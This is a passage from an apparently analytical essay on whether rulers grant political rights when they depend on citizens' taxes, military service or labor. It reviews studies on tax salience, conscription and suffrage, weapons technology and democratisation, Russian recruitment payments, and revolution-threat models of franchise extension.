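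Luis Martínez compared the effects of property tax revenue in Colombia, which rose when officials updated old land valuations, with those of oil royalties, which rose with the world price. An increase in tax revenue improved schooling, health and water supply more than the same increase in royalties. Higher royalties also made mayors and other senior officials more likely to be prosecuted and removed from office. Weigel cites both studies, along with work by Fernanda Brollo and colleagues on Brazil, as evidence that local governments are less corrupt and spend more on public goods when taxes form a larger share of their revenue.

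Because these results are about governments, they are more useful for the dependence thesis than another measure of complaints. But they don't establish that a mayor's need for tax was the cause. Residents may know more about a tax they pay than about a grant to the town hall. Royalties also rise and fall with the oil price, and a careful mayor would hesitate to hire teachers with money that might disappear in two years. Municipalities that want a better tax office may already have more capable officials, although Gadenne reduces this problem by following the same places before and after they joined. Residents in both countries could already vote out their mayor, so the studies concern public services under elected governments and can't show that taxation wins people the vote.

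A ruler who needs tax has reason to concede only if concessions bring in more of it. In the decision rule set out earlier, that gain is the gap between p1, the share that willing people contribute, and p0, the share that force can extract. Recent trials have tried to measure this gap directly, and giving people a voice did little to raise payments. In Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, residents who took part in online town halls thought better of the city government and felt they had more say. But the International Growth Centre (IGC), a research organisation, reports that they were no more likely to pay their property tax than people who had not taken part. In a laboratory study, the political scientist Lily Tsai and her colleagues expected people to pay more tax if they were offered a chance to take part in decisions, but they did not, according to MIT's *How government accountability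 and responsiveness affect tax payment* (2025). Tsai suggests that the offer may mean little to people who live without direct ways to make their views known.

Public services seem to encourage people to pay tax more than a say in government does. In an experiment with 5,494 people in Freetown, Montenbruck (2023) gave randomly chosen property owners and tenants information about public services, and property tax payments rose by 20 percent on average. Among residents of cheaper properties, the share who paid rose by 7 to 16 percentage points when the services were nearby and met their most urgent needs. If these results hold more widely, a government that needs tax has good reason to provide services and tell people about them, but much less reason to share power. However, the trials cover short periods, and an online meeting is a very small concession compared with a parliament that can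 refuse a tax.

### Taxes that people hardly notice

Governments can also choose taxes that provoke fewer demands. In Kananga, everyone the collectors registered became more likely to take part in politics, but only about one in nine owners paid, so the government faced much more scrutiny for little revenue. Weigel suggests that rulers who foresee this will prefer taxes on trade and consumption, which people pay through higher prices. In *Strategic Taxation* (2023), Martin makes the related argument that leaders hold back from taxing citizens who would demand more in return.

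People overlook taxes they don't see. In an experiment at a Californian grocery store, published in 2009, Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft put up price tags that included the sales tax, which the store normally added at the till. Sales of the tagged goods fell by about 8 percent, though the tax had not changed. In the same year, Amy Finkelstein found that American road tolls rose to between 20 and 40 percent above their expected level after drivers began paying them electronically. The authorities also became less reluctant to raise tolls around elections. This is direct evidence that governments respond to what people notice, not only to what they pay.

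Income tax can be hard to notice too. The United States has withheld it from wages since 1943, so most workers have the tax taken out before they are paid. Sjursen's experiment suggests that people would make weaker demands under such a tax than under one they hand over themselves. Yu (2026) argues in *Tax Salience, Political Participation and Accountability* that people in China underestimate the taxes they pay and overestimate the value of the public goods they receive. Yu's trial, with more than 2,000 Chinese citizens, is designed to test whether correcting those beliefs changes their view of the government and their participation in politics. The trial's April 2026 registration doesn't include results.

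A sales tax can still cause a revolt when a government introduces it all at once. Wilson Prichard's *Taxation, Responsiveness and Accountability in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2015) describes how Ghana introduced a value-added tax of 17.5 percent in 1995 and withdrew it within months, after mass protests in which several people died. The government tried again in 1998, at 10 percent and after much more consultation. When it raised the rate in 2000, it promised the extra money to a fund for education, and a later increase paid for national health insurance.

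## Military service and the right to vote

Conscription is compulsory military service, usually for a limited time and little pay. It is a form of tax, taken in labor and danger rather than money. Revolutionary France raised the first modern conscript army in the 1790s. In the First World War, France and Germany each drafted roughly a fifth of their people, and Britain mobilized 6.2 million men, about 13 percent of its population. Most of these men paid little direct tax, but the war could not go on without them, and many historians have argued that they received the vote in return for their service.

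The dates of suffrage reforms are weaker evidence for a link with military service than they first appear. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni 2008) lists nine European countries that adopted universal suffrage for men and women around the two world wars. Four of them, Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands and Sweden, took no part in the First World War, so their conscripts were not dying at the front.

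### Why soldiers might get the vote

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski used the term "military participation ratio" for the share of a population that a state uses in war. He expected societies with a high ratio to be more equal. History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005) quotes him as saying that social structure depends mainly on who has "the ability to use violence". A ruler who arms a fifth of the population has to keep far more people content than one who fights with a few hundred armoured horsemen. Andreski also warned that the passive resistance of the masses is most dangerous to rulers when the state is fighting for survival. The ratio therefore reflects both rulers' need for the population and their fear of it. But a high ratio doesn't guarantee political rights, since the Soviet Union put more than 30 million people into uniform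 in the Second World War and remained a one-party dictatorship.

Ticchi and Vindigni try to explain why soldiers would receive a vote rather than money. In their model, a rich elite governs and poorer citizens serve in the army. Officers can't fully observe how hard each soldier fights, so soldiers need a reward that makes the effort worthwhile. The elite can promise to pay them after the war, but in a long peace it will be tempted to stop, and soldiers who foresee this won't fight hard. The vote solves the problem because a poor majority can then set taxes and benefits itself. The elite promises the vote during the war and grants it soon afterwards, while another war is still likely and it needs soldiers who will fight.

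A simplified example with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose the payments would cost the elite 30 and granting the vote would cost it 35, because voters would take more. If the elite breaks its promise, it will lose the next war. The chance of another war is 50 percent just after the last one and 10 percent once peace is established.

| Cost of defeat | Expected loss from breaking the promise just after the war | Expected loss in settled peace | What the elite does |
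|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 5 | Concedes nothing |
| 100 | 50 | 10 | Grants the vote |
| 400 | 200 | 40 | Pays soldiers and keeps power |

If the elite would lose 100 in a defeat, it would keep up the payments while war threatened but not in settled peace, so soldiers don't trust a promise of payments. They trust a promise of the vote, because the elite must grant it while it would still lose a lot by breaking its promise, and the model assumes that the elite can't take the vote back. If the elite would lose 400, soldiers trust it to keep paying even in settled peace, and it doesn't need to share power. The vote is therefore most likely when the threat is moderate.

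Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why Germany, with its exposed borders, built a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and the United States, protected by the sea, extended the vote. France fits badly, since it shared a border with Germany and had given men the vote in 1848. The Kaiser's promise at Easter 1917 to reform Prussia's unequal voting system after the war also fits badly, because Germany had rarely been in greater danger and, according to the model, its rulers should have been able to rely on payments instead. The vote is also not always permanent, since Italy, Germany and Japan all had broad male electorates in the 1920s and later became dictatorships.

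A rival explanation is that an elite may let poorer men vote to convince other countries that it will spend heavily on its military. Vesperoni and Wärneryd (2016), in *Democracy and International Conflict*, point out that poorer voters pay less of the tax bill, so they should want a larger military budget than the rich do. Their evidence includes an 1872 speech in which Benjamin Disraeli, who had steered the reform of 1867 through the House of Commons, said that the working classes wanted to maintain the empire. He was addressing a party banquet five years after the reform, so he may have been trying to present it favorably. But Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 without conscripting an army, so a bargain with conscripts can't explain any of those reforms.

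### Conscription, war and 47 voting reforms

In *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (2018), Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues tested the link between conscription and the right to vote with data from 1817 to the early 2000s. They started with 9,480 country-years, each representing one country in one year, and dropped those in which all men could already vote. That left 1,371. In 47 of these, a government extended the vote to more men by lowering class barriers, first in Portugal in 1834 and last in Brazil in 1985.

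Conscription by itself made no detectable difference. Conscription during a war did, as the estimated chance of an extension in a given year shows:

| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

These estimates allow for differences in income, economic growth, urbanisation, land ownership and dependence on oil and minerals. Only the figure for conscription in wartime differs significantly from the others. The link also held when Ingesson and colleagues compared each country with itself over time, and when they looked only at countries that had introduced conscription in the previous five years.

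This result depends on very few events. The researchers had data on all the control variables for only 837 country-years, and the averages they report imply about 25 extensions of the vote among them. Only about 110 of those country-years lacked conscription, and a rate of 1.5 percent a year implies fewer than two extensions among them. If wars were about equally common with and without conscription, roughly 100 country-years had both war and conscription, so the 11.9 percent rate probably reflects about a dozen extensions. Recoding three or four of them could change that rate a good deal.

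The estimated effect also depends heavily on the adjustments. With the adjustments, the odds of an extension of the right to vote were about nine times as high in a country fighting with conscripts as in a country at peace without conscription. In the simpler model, which covers 1,366 country-years, they were only about twice as high.

As a placebo test, Ingesson and colleagues repeated the analysis for reforms that gave the vote only to women. States rarely drafted women, so conscription should not have affected these reforms. They found no significant effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for men. The test also leaves out laws that enfranchised men and women together, such as Britain's in 1918.

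Conscription had no detectable link with transitions to democracy, in war or in peace, across 6,317 country-years. Only three of the transitions happened in the same year as a franchise extension, so most of them probably involved other changes, such as making ministers answer to parliament. Conscript armies did not protect democracies from coups either. Argentina and Turkey had conscription and repeated coups, and conscripts took part in Chile's 1973 coup.

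Ingesson and colleagues conclude that governments gave the vote as compensation rather than out of fear. They expected fear of armed men to produce wider reforms, especially when the soldiers came home. The conclusion is reasonable but uncertain, because a frightened government might offer the vote because it is a smaller concession than control over ministers.

Rousseau's *War and Rights* finds that war reduces rights at first, but that rights expand as the war grows longer and larger.

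### Britain, Canada and Germany

Britain introduced conscription in 1916, and in the same year Parliament had to accept that it could not hold a proper election. Men could vote only if they had lived in one place for a set period, which technically disqualified large numbers of the soldiers at the front, as Brian Walker explains in *History Ireland*. Party disputes prevented a quick fix, and a conference under the Speaker of the House of Commons worked out a larger reform. The reform almost tripled the electorate, from 7.7 million to 21.4 million, according to the UK Parliament's history page *Representation of the People Act 1918*.

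As the dependence thesis predicts, parts of the UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Act* (1918) tied the vote closely to military service. Most men could vote at 21, but those who had served in the war could vote from 19. Conscientious objectors lost the vote until five years after the war unless they had done approved work.

Members of Parliament mostly made arguments about fairness. In the UK House of Commons debate of 20 November 1917, Major Hunt argued that a man good enough to risk his life for his country was good enough to vote for it. He added that men who came home without political power might be justified in taking it by force. Colonel Wilson said that votes for soldiers and sailors were, for him, very largely the whole object of the bill, but insisted that he was asking for a right and not a reward. Neither man claimed that soldiers would fight harder if they could vote,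 and the government already had the power to conscript them. David Lloyd George, who was prime minister in 1917, wrote in 1923 that conscription had made the country see how unjust it was to make men risk their lives for a policy they had no share in.

The state's dependence on soldiers may still have led to the reform, since mass conscription made the old voting rules look so unfair. But unlike bargaining, this process works only if people in power accept that sacrifice deserves a vote.

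The treatment of women is harder to explain by need. The 1918 Act gave the vote to women of 30 or over who met a modest property test or whose husbands did. It left out the many younger women who had worked in munitions factories. According to the UK Parliament's page *The Representation of the People Act 1918*, the Speaker later said the conference chose the age to keep the numbers of male and female voters roughly equal.

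Canada's government was more openly calculating. In 1917 it faced an election and wanted to introduce conscription, which was unpopular. The Military Voters Act gave the vote to everyone serving in the Canadian forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and men under 21. A second law, the Wartime Elections Act, gave the vote to soldiers' wives, mothers and sisters, and took it from conscientious objectors and many immigrants from enemy countries. Ingesson and colleagues describe the Military Voters Act as an exchange of votes for service, but the government also needed the soldiers' votes. The two laws added many voters who were likely to back conscription, and the soldiers voted overwhelmingly for the government.

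Bismarck gave all German men the vote in 1867, for the parliament of the North German Confederation, the Prussian-led union that preceded the empire, and the empire kept the rule. Ingesson and colleagues wrongly date this to 1871, after the victory over France, and connect it to conscription. Bismarck had already proposed it in April 1866, before Prussia's short war with Austria. He wanted to attract German nationalists, and he expected country people to vote more conservatively than the middle-class liberals who opposed him. The correct date is still a year after a war that Prussia fought with conscripts, so the error need not damage the statistical result, but Bismarck's motives had little to do with rewarding soldiers.

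Prussia had by then conscripted men for half a century. Its law of 1814 required five years in the standing army, two of them in the reserve, and another fourteen in the militia. Prussia's own parliament, which on many questions mattered more to Prussians than the national one, continued to weight votes by taxes paid. In May 1918, with millions of Germans under arms, its lower house rejected the government's proposal for equal suffrage, which the Kaiser had promised during the war. Reform came that November, when revolution ended the monarchy.

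### Freedom, pensions and college places

Prussia's rulers had made a different kind of concession when they first built a mass army. Napoleon crushed the old army in 1806. The next year the government abolished serfdom, and in 1814 it made military service universal. Ticchi and Vindigni cite Andreski and the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who both connect the two reforms. Russia followed a similar course after losing the Crimean War, freeing its serfs in 1861 and later adopting universal conscription. In both countries, the need for soldiers may have helped bring personal freedom long before it brought political rights.

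Elsewhere the rewards were public services and cash. Japan set up a Ministry of Health and Welfare in 1938, after the army had lobbied hard for it. An increasingly authoritarian government was investing in future recruits. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that governments raised taxes on the wealthy steeply in both world wars because people felt that those profiting at home should also sacrifice something.

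In the United States, the largest early programme of social spending was for veterans. Congress began paying pensions in 1862 to disabled Union soldiers and the families of the dead. In 1890 it extended them to nearly any veteran who could no longer do manual work, whatever the cause. According to Skocpol's *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992), pensions took more than a quarter of the federal budget between 1880 and 1910. The army no longer needed these men, so its need for soldiers cannot explain why the pensions grew. Veterans were a large bloc of voters in closely fought northern states, and Republicans competed hard for them. Major Hunt reminded the House of Commons in 1917 that returned soldiers had dominated several American presidential elections.

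The GI Bill came much closer to the time when the government needed soldiers. Congress passed it in June 1944, two weeks after the Normandy landings. It paid for college or job training, guaranteed home loans and supported veterans who could not find work. About half of the 16 million Americans who had served used the education and training benefits. But conscription was already supplying the soldiers, and the bill's supporters worried a great deal about what would happen when the troops all came home at once. In 1932, thousands of First World War veterans had camped in Washington to demand early payment of a promised bonus, until the army drove them out.

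### Soldiers whom governments did not reward

Black Americans served in each of these wars and gained much less. About 180,000 fought for the Union in the Civil War. Republicans cited their service in 1869 when Congress passed the Fifteenth Amendment, which barred states from denying the vote because of race. By the early 1900s southern states had taken the vote away from most Black men. Around 380,000 Black Americans served in the First World War, most of them in labor units, and the writer W. E. B. Du Bois urged his readers to set aside their grievances until the war ended. Congress passed no civil rights law when it ended, and in 1919 white mobs attacked Black people in more than two dozen places and killed several veterans.

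More than a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, and again much of the reward never reached them. The GI Bill formally covered veterans of every race, but local banks and officials controlled most of the benefits. Ira Katznelson, in *When Affirmative Action Was White* (2005), cites a 1947 survey of Mississippi cities in which two of 3,229 guaranteed loans had gone to Black veterans.

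The clearest concession came from a threat to withhold service. In 1948 the union leader A. Philip Randolph told President Truman that Black men would refuse to join a segregated army under the new peacetime draft. Truman ordered equal treatment in the armed forces that July, but he also faced an election in November and needed Black voters in northern cities. His order applied only to the military, and most Black southerners could not vote until after the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

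More than a million Indians served Britain in the First World War. In August 1917 the British government announced that it would move India gradually towards self-government, and an act of 1919 let about five million people, including many former soldiers, vote for provincial councils with limited powers. But earlier in 1919 the colonial government had extended its wartime power to detain people without trial, and in April troops killed hundreds of unarmed people at Amritsar in Punjab, the province that had supplied the most recruits. In the Gold Coast, now Ghana, veterans of the Second World War marched in 1948 to ask for benefits they said Britain had promised. Police shot three of them dead, and the riots that followed did more to bring about a new constitution than the men's military service had.

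France treated two groups of African soldiers differently during the First World War. The inhabitants of four old towns in coastal Senegal had long elected a deputy to the French parliament. In 1915 and 1916 that deputy, Blaise Diagne, won them secure French citizenship in exchange for conscription on the same terms as Frenchmen. Recruiters took far more men from the rest of French West Africa, often by force, and those men remained subjects without a vote. In December 1944, French troops at Thiaroye, near Dakar, shot and killed at least 35 African soldiers who had returned from German prison camps and were demanding back pay. France froze African veterans' pensions when the colonies became independent, and did not raise the main war pensions to the French level until 2007.

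Ronald Krebs argues in *Fighting for Rights* (2006) that serving in the army is not enough to win a minority equal treatment. The minority also has to make its claim in terms that leaders find hard to reject. He compares Black Americans with the Druze, an Arabic-speaking religious minority whom Israel has conscripted since 1956. Druze leaders could say that they had met Jewish politicians' own test of citizenship, and they had some success. Levy (2012), in *Rewarding Sacrifice*, builds on Krebs and proposes that soldiers gain more when a large share of the population serves, when the country faces a serious threat and when people think of citizenship as a duty to take part. Levy also expects rank and role to matter, because a man who unloads ships earns less prestige than one who fights. Levy does not test these hypotheses.

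How much rulers stood to lose from the concession seems at least as important. British politicians could enfranchise working men in 1918 and still expect to win elections. Real self-government for India would have ended British rule there, and equal voting in Mississippi would have ended white control of the state. This loss, c in the earlier decision rule, was far greater in India and Mississippi, even where the army's need for men was just as great.

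Forcing men to serve also became harder. France's forced recruitment in West Africa set off a large revolt in 1915 and 1916, which took thousands of troops to put down. When France needed more men in 1918, it sent Diagne to ask for them, with promises of medals, tax relief and jobs. He returned with about 63,000 recruits, well above his target, but France kept few of the promises.

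## Weapons that let rulers do with fewer soldiers

The governments that rewarded soldiers with votes, pensions or college places needed hundreds of thousands or millions of men. Armies that large became common only after the mid-nineteenth century, and they shrank again in the late twentieth, partly because weapons and transport changed. The later decline is the closest history comes to a test of what rulers do when machines take over soldiers' work.

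### Railways and the mass army

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, compiled data on the size of the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They argue that supplies had long limited the size of armies. An army lived largely off the land it crossed, and Napoleon's troops moved fast partly because they would have starved if they stayed in one place. Trains could carry enough food for millions of men, and the telegraph let generals command them. France was the first to use railways heavily in a war, in Italy in 1859.

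The averages below cover only the years in which a great power was at war:

| Century | Average size of forces | Average share of population | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% | 19.0% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% | 8.2% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% | 16.1% |

The 19 percent figure is for Sweden in 1632, when most of its troops were foreigners. The average for the twentieth century mixes the world wars with much smaller ones, so France shows the change better. It had almost 2 percent of its people under arms in the 1690s and 2.7 percent in 1794, after the revolutionary government had called on the whole nation to fight. In the First World War it had more than 15 percent.

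After 1859, great powers at war mobilised about 2 percentage points more of their people than before, and after 1970, when cruise missiles became practical, about 2 points less. Each extra thousand kilometres of railway was associated with about 44,000 more troops. Onorato and colleagues cite research showing that governments facing threats tended to nationalise their railways rather than extend them, which counts against the explanation that states built more track because they planned to fight. They also note that between 1813 and 1917 Britain's army grew by 1,231 percent, while its navy, which had little use for trains, grew by about 150 percent.

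The evidence that precision weapons ended the mass army is weaker. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the link between missiles and smaller forces disappears if both world wars are left out. Testing nuclear weapons instead of missiles gives similar results, so we can't tell from the figures which technology mattered. Countries with cruise missiles also didn't become significantly more likely to give up conscription.

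Democracies mobilised a larger share of their people than other states did, by a little over one percentage point. This could mean that citizens with rights fight more willingly. If so, rights helped to produce mass armies as well as resulting from them. The figures leave out colonial troops, as *Online Appendix for Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* explains. The Indians who served Britain in the First World War therefore don't count towards Britain's share.

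### Taxing the rich to match the soldiers' sacrifice

Mass war also led states to tax the rich more heavily. During the First World War, the top rate of income tax rose from 7 to 77 percent in the United States. In France it rose from 2 percent in 1915 to 50 percent in 1919, according to Scheve and Stasavage's figures, quoted by Michigan Radio (2015). In *Taxing the Rich*, a presentation of their book's research, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) compared top rates in 20 countries over two centuries. They found that mass mobilisation raised the top rate by 15 to 17 percentage points and that giving all men the vote had no detectable effect.

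Taxes on ordinary people rose too, but far less than taxes on the rich. In Britain, all taxes together took 5.4 percent of a £100 income in 1913 and 9.9 percent in 1918. For a £10,000 income, the share rose from 8 to 42.5 percent.

Scheve and Stasavage attribute the rise in taxes on the rich to the argument that a state that conscripts poor men to fight should, in fairness, tax rich men more heavily. In Canada, the finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May and introduced an income tax in July. As with the British vote in 1918, the argument could change policy only if people in power accepted it or expected voters to.

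Three objections concern the explanation more than the pattern. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, argue that the rich resist higher taxes because they expect the war to destroy some of their wealth, and that mass war raises their taxes only where they lack the resources to prevent it. Lukas Haffert's *War mobilization or war destruction* finds that badly damaged countries held back from taxing the rich because they needed capital for rebuilding. Scheve and Stasavage had also examined destruction, and report that Britain and the United States, which lost relatively little, raised taxes on the rich no more strongly than France did. A review of their book *Taxing the Rich* from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts the link between mass war and taxes on the rich but calls the evidence for the fairness argument thin.

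Top tax rates later fell, and Scheve and Stasavage think this was because nobody could appeal to the sacrifice of conscripts any more. They found no link between top rates and controls on moving capital abroad, which counts against globalisation as the cause. But if the end of mass war lowered taxes on the rich, it did so after a long delay. The top American rate was still about 70 percent in 1981, eight years after the draft ended, and had dropped to 28 percent by 1988.

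### Better weapons and failed uprisings

Rulers also use soldiers against their own people. In *Jumping the Gun*, Hariri and Wingender (2023) recorded when each independent country between 1820 and 2010 adopted 29 weapons that governments can use against crowds, from the flintlock musket to the combat helicopter. They scored each country based on how many it had adopted.

Poor countries acquired modern weapons long before they acquired modern economies. The poorest countries in 2010 had lower incomes per person than the richest had in 1820, according to Scientia's research summary *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development*. Yet by 2010 they had adopted as many of the modern weapons as rich countries had by the 1960s. Weapons also became cheap for what they could do. An assault rifle costs the American government about two and a half times what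 a flintlock did.

Comparing well-armed autocracies with poorly armed ones would be misleading, because a ruler with a firm grip on power may also be better able to buy weapons. Hariri and Wingender therefore use an instrumental variable based on the weapons other countries have adopted, giving nearer countries more weight. If a country has only two others to copy, one 500 kilometres away and one 2,000, the nearer one counts four times as much. If only the nearer one has tanks, the country's exposure to tanks is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ruler has no control over this number, and the analysis uses only the part of the ruler's arsenal that it predicts.

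On this estimate, an autocracy with the most advanced weapons was about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become a democracy in any year than one with the least advanced. Over ten years, the difference is about 14 points. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*, uprisings contributed to two in three of the democratisations in the period. Weapons that defeat uprisings would therefore block the most common route to democracy.

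Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, repeated the analysis with the original data. The main results held when they gave newer weapons more weight and left out one country, decade or region at a time. They were less sure of the instrument's assumption that other countries' weapons affect a country's politics only through its own weapons. Hariri and Wingender had supported this assumption by reporting that the instrument was unrelated to income, trade, wars and military disputes.

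Sen and colleagues shuffled the instrument's values 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled values produced links as strong as the real ones. This happened 21 times for wars, once for income and never for trade or disputes, so the instrument seems to be related to all four. They did not rebuild the instrument for every shuffle because that would have taken about ten days of computing. Shuffling can also exaggerate such links if it breaks up patterns that last from year to year. Still, a region that is arming may also be fighting or trading more, and either could affect democracy directly. The direction of the result is more certain than its estimated size of 1.3 points.

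Hariri and Wingender (2025) found in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* that in autocracies with weapons below the median, the chance of democratisation was 15 percentage points higher a year after a resistance movement began. In better-armed autocracies the increase was small and statistically insignificant. These are correlations, and because they compare countries within the same year, they can't show how the worldwide improvement in weapons affected democratisation. Dozens of countries became democracies between the mid-1970s and the late 1990s, when armies were better armed than ever, so other forces outweighed any advantage modern weapons gave autocrats in those years.

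Advanced weapons did not protect rulers from military coups. A ruler with tanks needs fewer soldiers but still needs them to be loyal.

### Less need for soldiers and cheaper repression

Hariri and Wingender explain in *The Perils of Modern Arms* that tanks and aircraft weakened ordinary people in two ways. First, these weapons do more damage per soldier and per dollar than muskets did, so a state needs fewer conscripts and less tax to fight, and has less reason to offer votes in return. Consistent with this, they found that among states spending the same amount on defence, those with better weapons had fewer soldiers. Second, the weapons let a small loyal force defeat a large crowd.

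Both changes make concessions less attractive under the earlier decision rule. The first lowers V, the value of what the population contributes. The second makes fear of revolt a weaker motive for concessions. Once better weapons make it easier to suppress a revolt than to prevent one with concessions, the ruler uses troops instead, even if the people are as useful and as angry as before.

The estimate of 1.3 points combines the effect of easier repression with the effect of needing fewer soldiers. The results on uprisings are evidence for the first effect, but nothing comparable isolates the second. The record therefore better supports the claim that modern weapons help rulers defeat opponents than the claim that rulers grant fewer rights when they need fewer men. The JOP Blog's *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness* summarises a companion study that links weapons ahead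 of a country's development to less democracy, more repression and more corrupt officials. That study relies on a similar instrument and doesn't separate the two effects either.

### How Russia buys soldiers

The war in Ukraine shows that advanced weapons don't always remove the need for soldiers. Both sides have precision missiles and huge numbers of drones, yet both have struggled to find enough infantry. In September 2022 Vladimir Putin ordered the call-up of 300,000 reservists, and hundreds of thousands of men left Russia within weeks. After that, the government relied mainly on money to recruit soldiers.

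In July 2024 Putin raised the federal signing bonus from 195,000 to 400,000 rubles, and regional governments add their own. The city of Moscow began offering 1.9 million rubles that month, so a recruit there could earn up to 5.2 million in the first year, about five times the average Russian wage. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, said that about 450,000 people signed contracts in 2024 and about 422,000 in 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence put Russia's target for 2026 at 409,000. The money is limited, and several regions, including Samara and Tatarstan, cut their bonuses sharply in late 2025.

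Russia still drafts young men for a year's service, with a quota of 261,000 for 2026, but officials say they don't send these conscripts to fight in Ukraine. Sending them would spread the losses far beyond the men who chose to sign military contracts, because families across the country have sons of draft age.

Prisoners were cheaper. From the summer of 2022 the Wagner group, a private army that worked for the Russian state, offered convicts a pardon in return for six months at the front. The BBC and the Russian news site Mediazona found from leaked records that Wagner recruited more than 48,000 prisoners, about 17,000 of whom died in the battle for Bakhmut. The defence ministry took over prison recruitment in 2023 and later replaced the six-month term with service until the end of the war. Since 2024, people facing criminal charges have also been able to get their cases suspended by enlisting.

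Russia's dependence on soldiers has produced large payments, and freedom for some convicts, but no new political rights. In March 2022 parliament made it a crime to "discredit" the armed forces. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, soldiers need the vote because they distrust promises of later pay. This helps explain why cash was enough in Russia, since a recruit who receives a bonus on signing needs to trust the government much less. Each man also makes his own deal, often in a poor region where the sum could buy a flat. Payments to recruits rose steeply when the army was short of men, as the dependence thesis predicts, but the gains went to those who signed and their families.

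### Conscription's return in Europe

Most European countries ended or suspended conscription after the Cold War, including France in 2001 and Germany in 2011. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Lithuania brought conscription back in 2015 and Sweden did so in 2017. After Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, Latvia brought it back in 2023 and Croatia in 2026. Croatia requires two months of basic training and became the tenth of the European Union's 27 members with compulsory service. France chose a paid ten-month service for volunteers, starting in 2026.

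Denmark never gave up its draft, which uses a lottery when too few people volunteer. Women who turned 18 after June 2025 enter the lottery on the same terms as men, and from 2026 service lasts eleven months instead of four. Danish women have had the right to vote in national elections since 1915, so they can't have won it through military service.

Under Germany's military service law, in force since January 2026, service is voluntary and pays about €2,600 a month before tax. Making it compulsory would take another act of parliament. Men born in 2008 or later must fill in a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve, and from mid-2027 they must attend a medical examination. The questionnaire is optional for women. The government wants 260,000 active soldiers by 2035, up from about 184,000. That would be roughly 0.3 percent of the population, compared with the fifth or so that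 Germany drafted in the First World War.

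## Strikes and the threat of revolution

A government that needs fewer soldiers may still need miners, railway workers and factory hands. Workers can put pressure on it by striking, which hurts only if someone needs their work, or by trying to overthrow it, which even people without work can do. The dependence thesis relies on the power to strike, while the best-known economic theory of how ordinary men won the vote relies on the threat of revolution.

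### A promise the poor can believe

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson ask why a rich elite would give the vote to people who will then tax it. In their model, the poor are usually too disorganised to revolt, but circumstances such as a slump or a lost war occasionally give them the chance. The elite can then tax itself and give the poor the money, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed. If they expect to wait a long time for another chance, they do better to revolt now. As in Ticchi and Vindigni's model of soldiers, the elite can solve the problem by granting a vote that it can't take back.

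In an imaginary country, 80 poor people earn 50 a year each and 20 rich people earn 300 each. The highest workable tax is 40 percent, and the state shares the revenue equally. A revolution would permanently destroy 48 percent of the country's income, and the poor would divide the rest.

| Outcome | Yearly income of a poor person |
|---|---|
| The elite rules and pays nothing | 50 |
| Revolution | 65 |
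| The poor vote and set the tax at 40% | 70 |

Now suppose the elite keeps power and pays the tax only in years when a revolt threatens. Let q be the chance that any given year is one of them, and let people value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. For a poor person deciding in a threatening year whether to revolt, the arrangement is worth as much as a steady income of

70 − 0.9 × (1 − q) × 20,

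where 20 is what the person loses in a year without payments. If q is 0.1, this comes to 53.8, which is less than the 65 from a revolution, so only the vote will prevent one. If q is 0.8, it comes to 66.4, and the payments are enough. The elite can keep power whenever q is above about 0.72.

A constant threat of revolution is therefore less likely to win people the vote than a rare one. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state before it became a democracy. They argue that the vote Bismarck had given German men in 1867 gave them little power, because parliament could not appoint ministers and landlords controlled rural voting. Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, calls such arguments ad hoc.

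In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich earn their income from their own property and would lose nothing if the poor vanished, whereas in Ticchi and Vindigni's model the elite needs poor men to fight. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, people whom nobody needs can still win rights, as long as they can credibly threaten a revolution. This is easier in their model than in practice, because the rich can't use repression and every attempted revolution succeeds.

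### Revolutions abroad and riots nearby

Researchers can't observe how frightened a government is, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, looked at revolutions in other countries. They reasoned that news of an uprising in Paris would encourage the discontented in Copenhagen and alarm the Danish king. They listed 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and used the 16 major ones in their main tests. Across 12 Western European countries, one more revolution abroad was associated with a rise of about 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote. It was also associated with 75 percent higher odds of a suffrage reform that year, which would turn a 3 percent chance into about 5 percent.

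Revolutions affected nearby countries more than distant ones. They had less effect where incomes were more unequal, perhaps because the rich there had more to lose from letting the poor set taxes.

The major revolutions cluster in a few years, chiefly 1820, 1830 and 1848, so it is hard to separate the effect of fear from that of anything else that spread across Europe at the same time, including the revolutionaries' ideas. When Aidt and Jensen controlled for whatever was particular to each year, their estimate shrank only a little but became less certain. They also acknowledge that reformers within the elite may have used news of revolutions abroad to persuade their colleagues.

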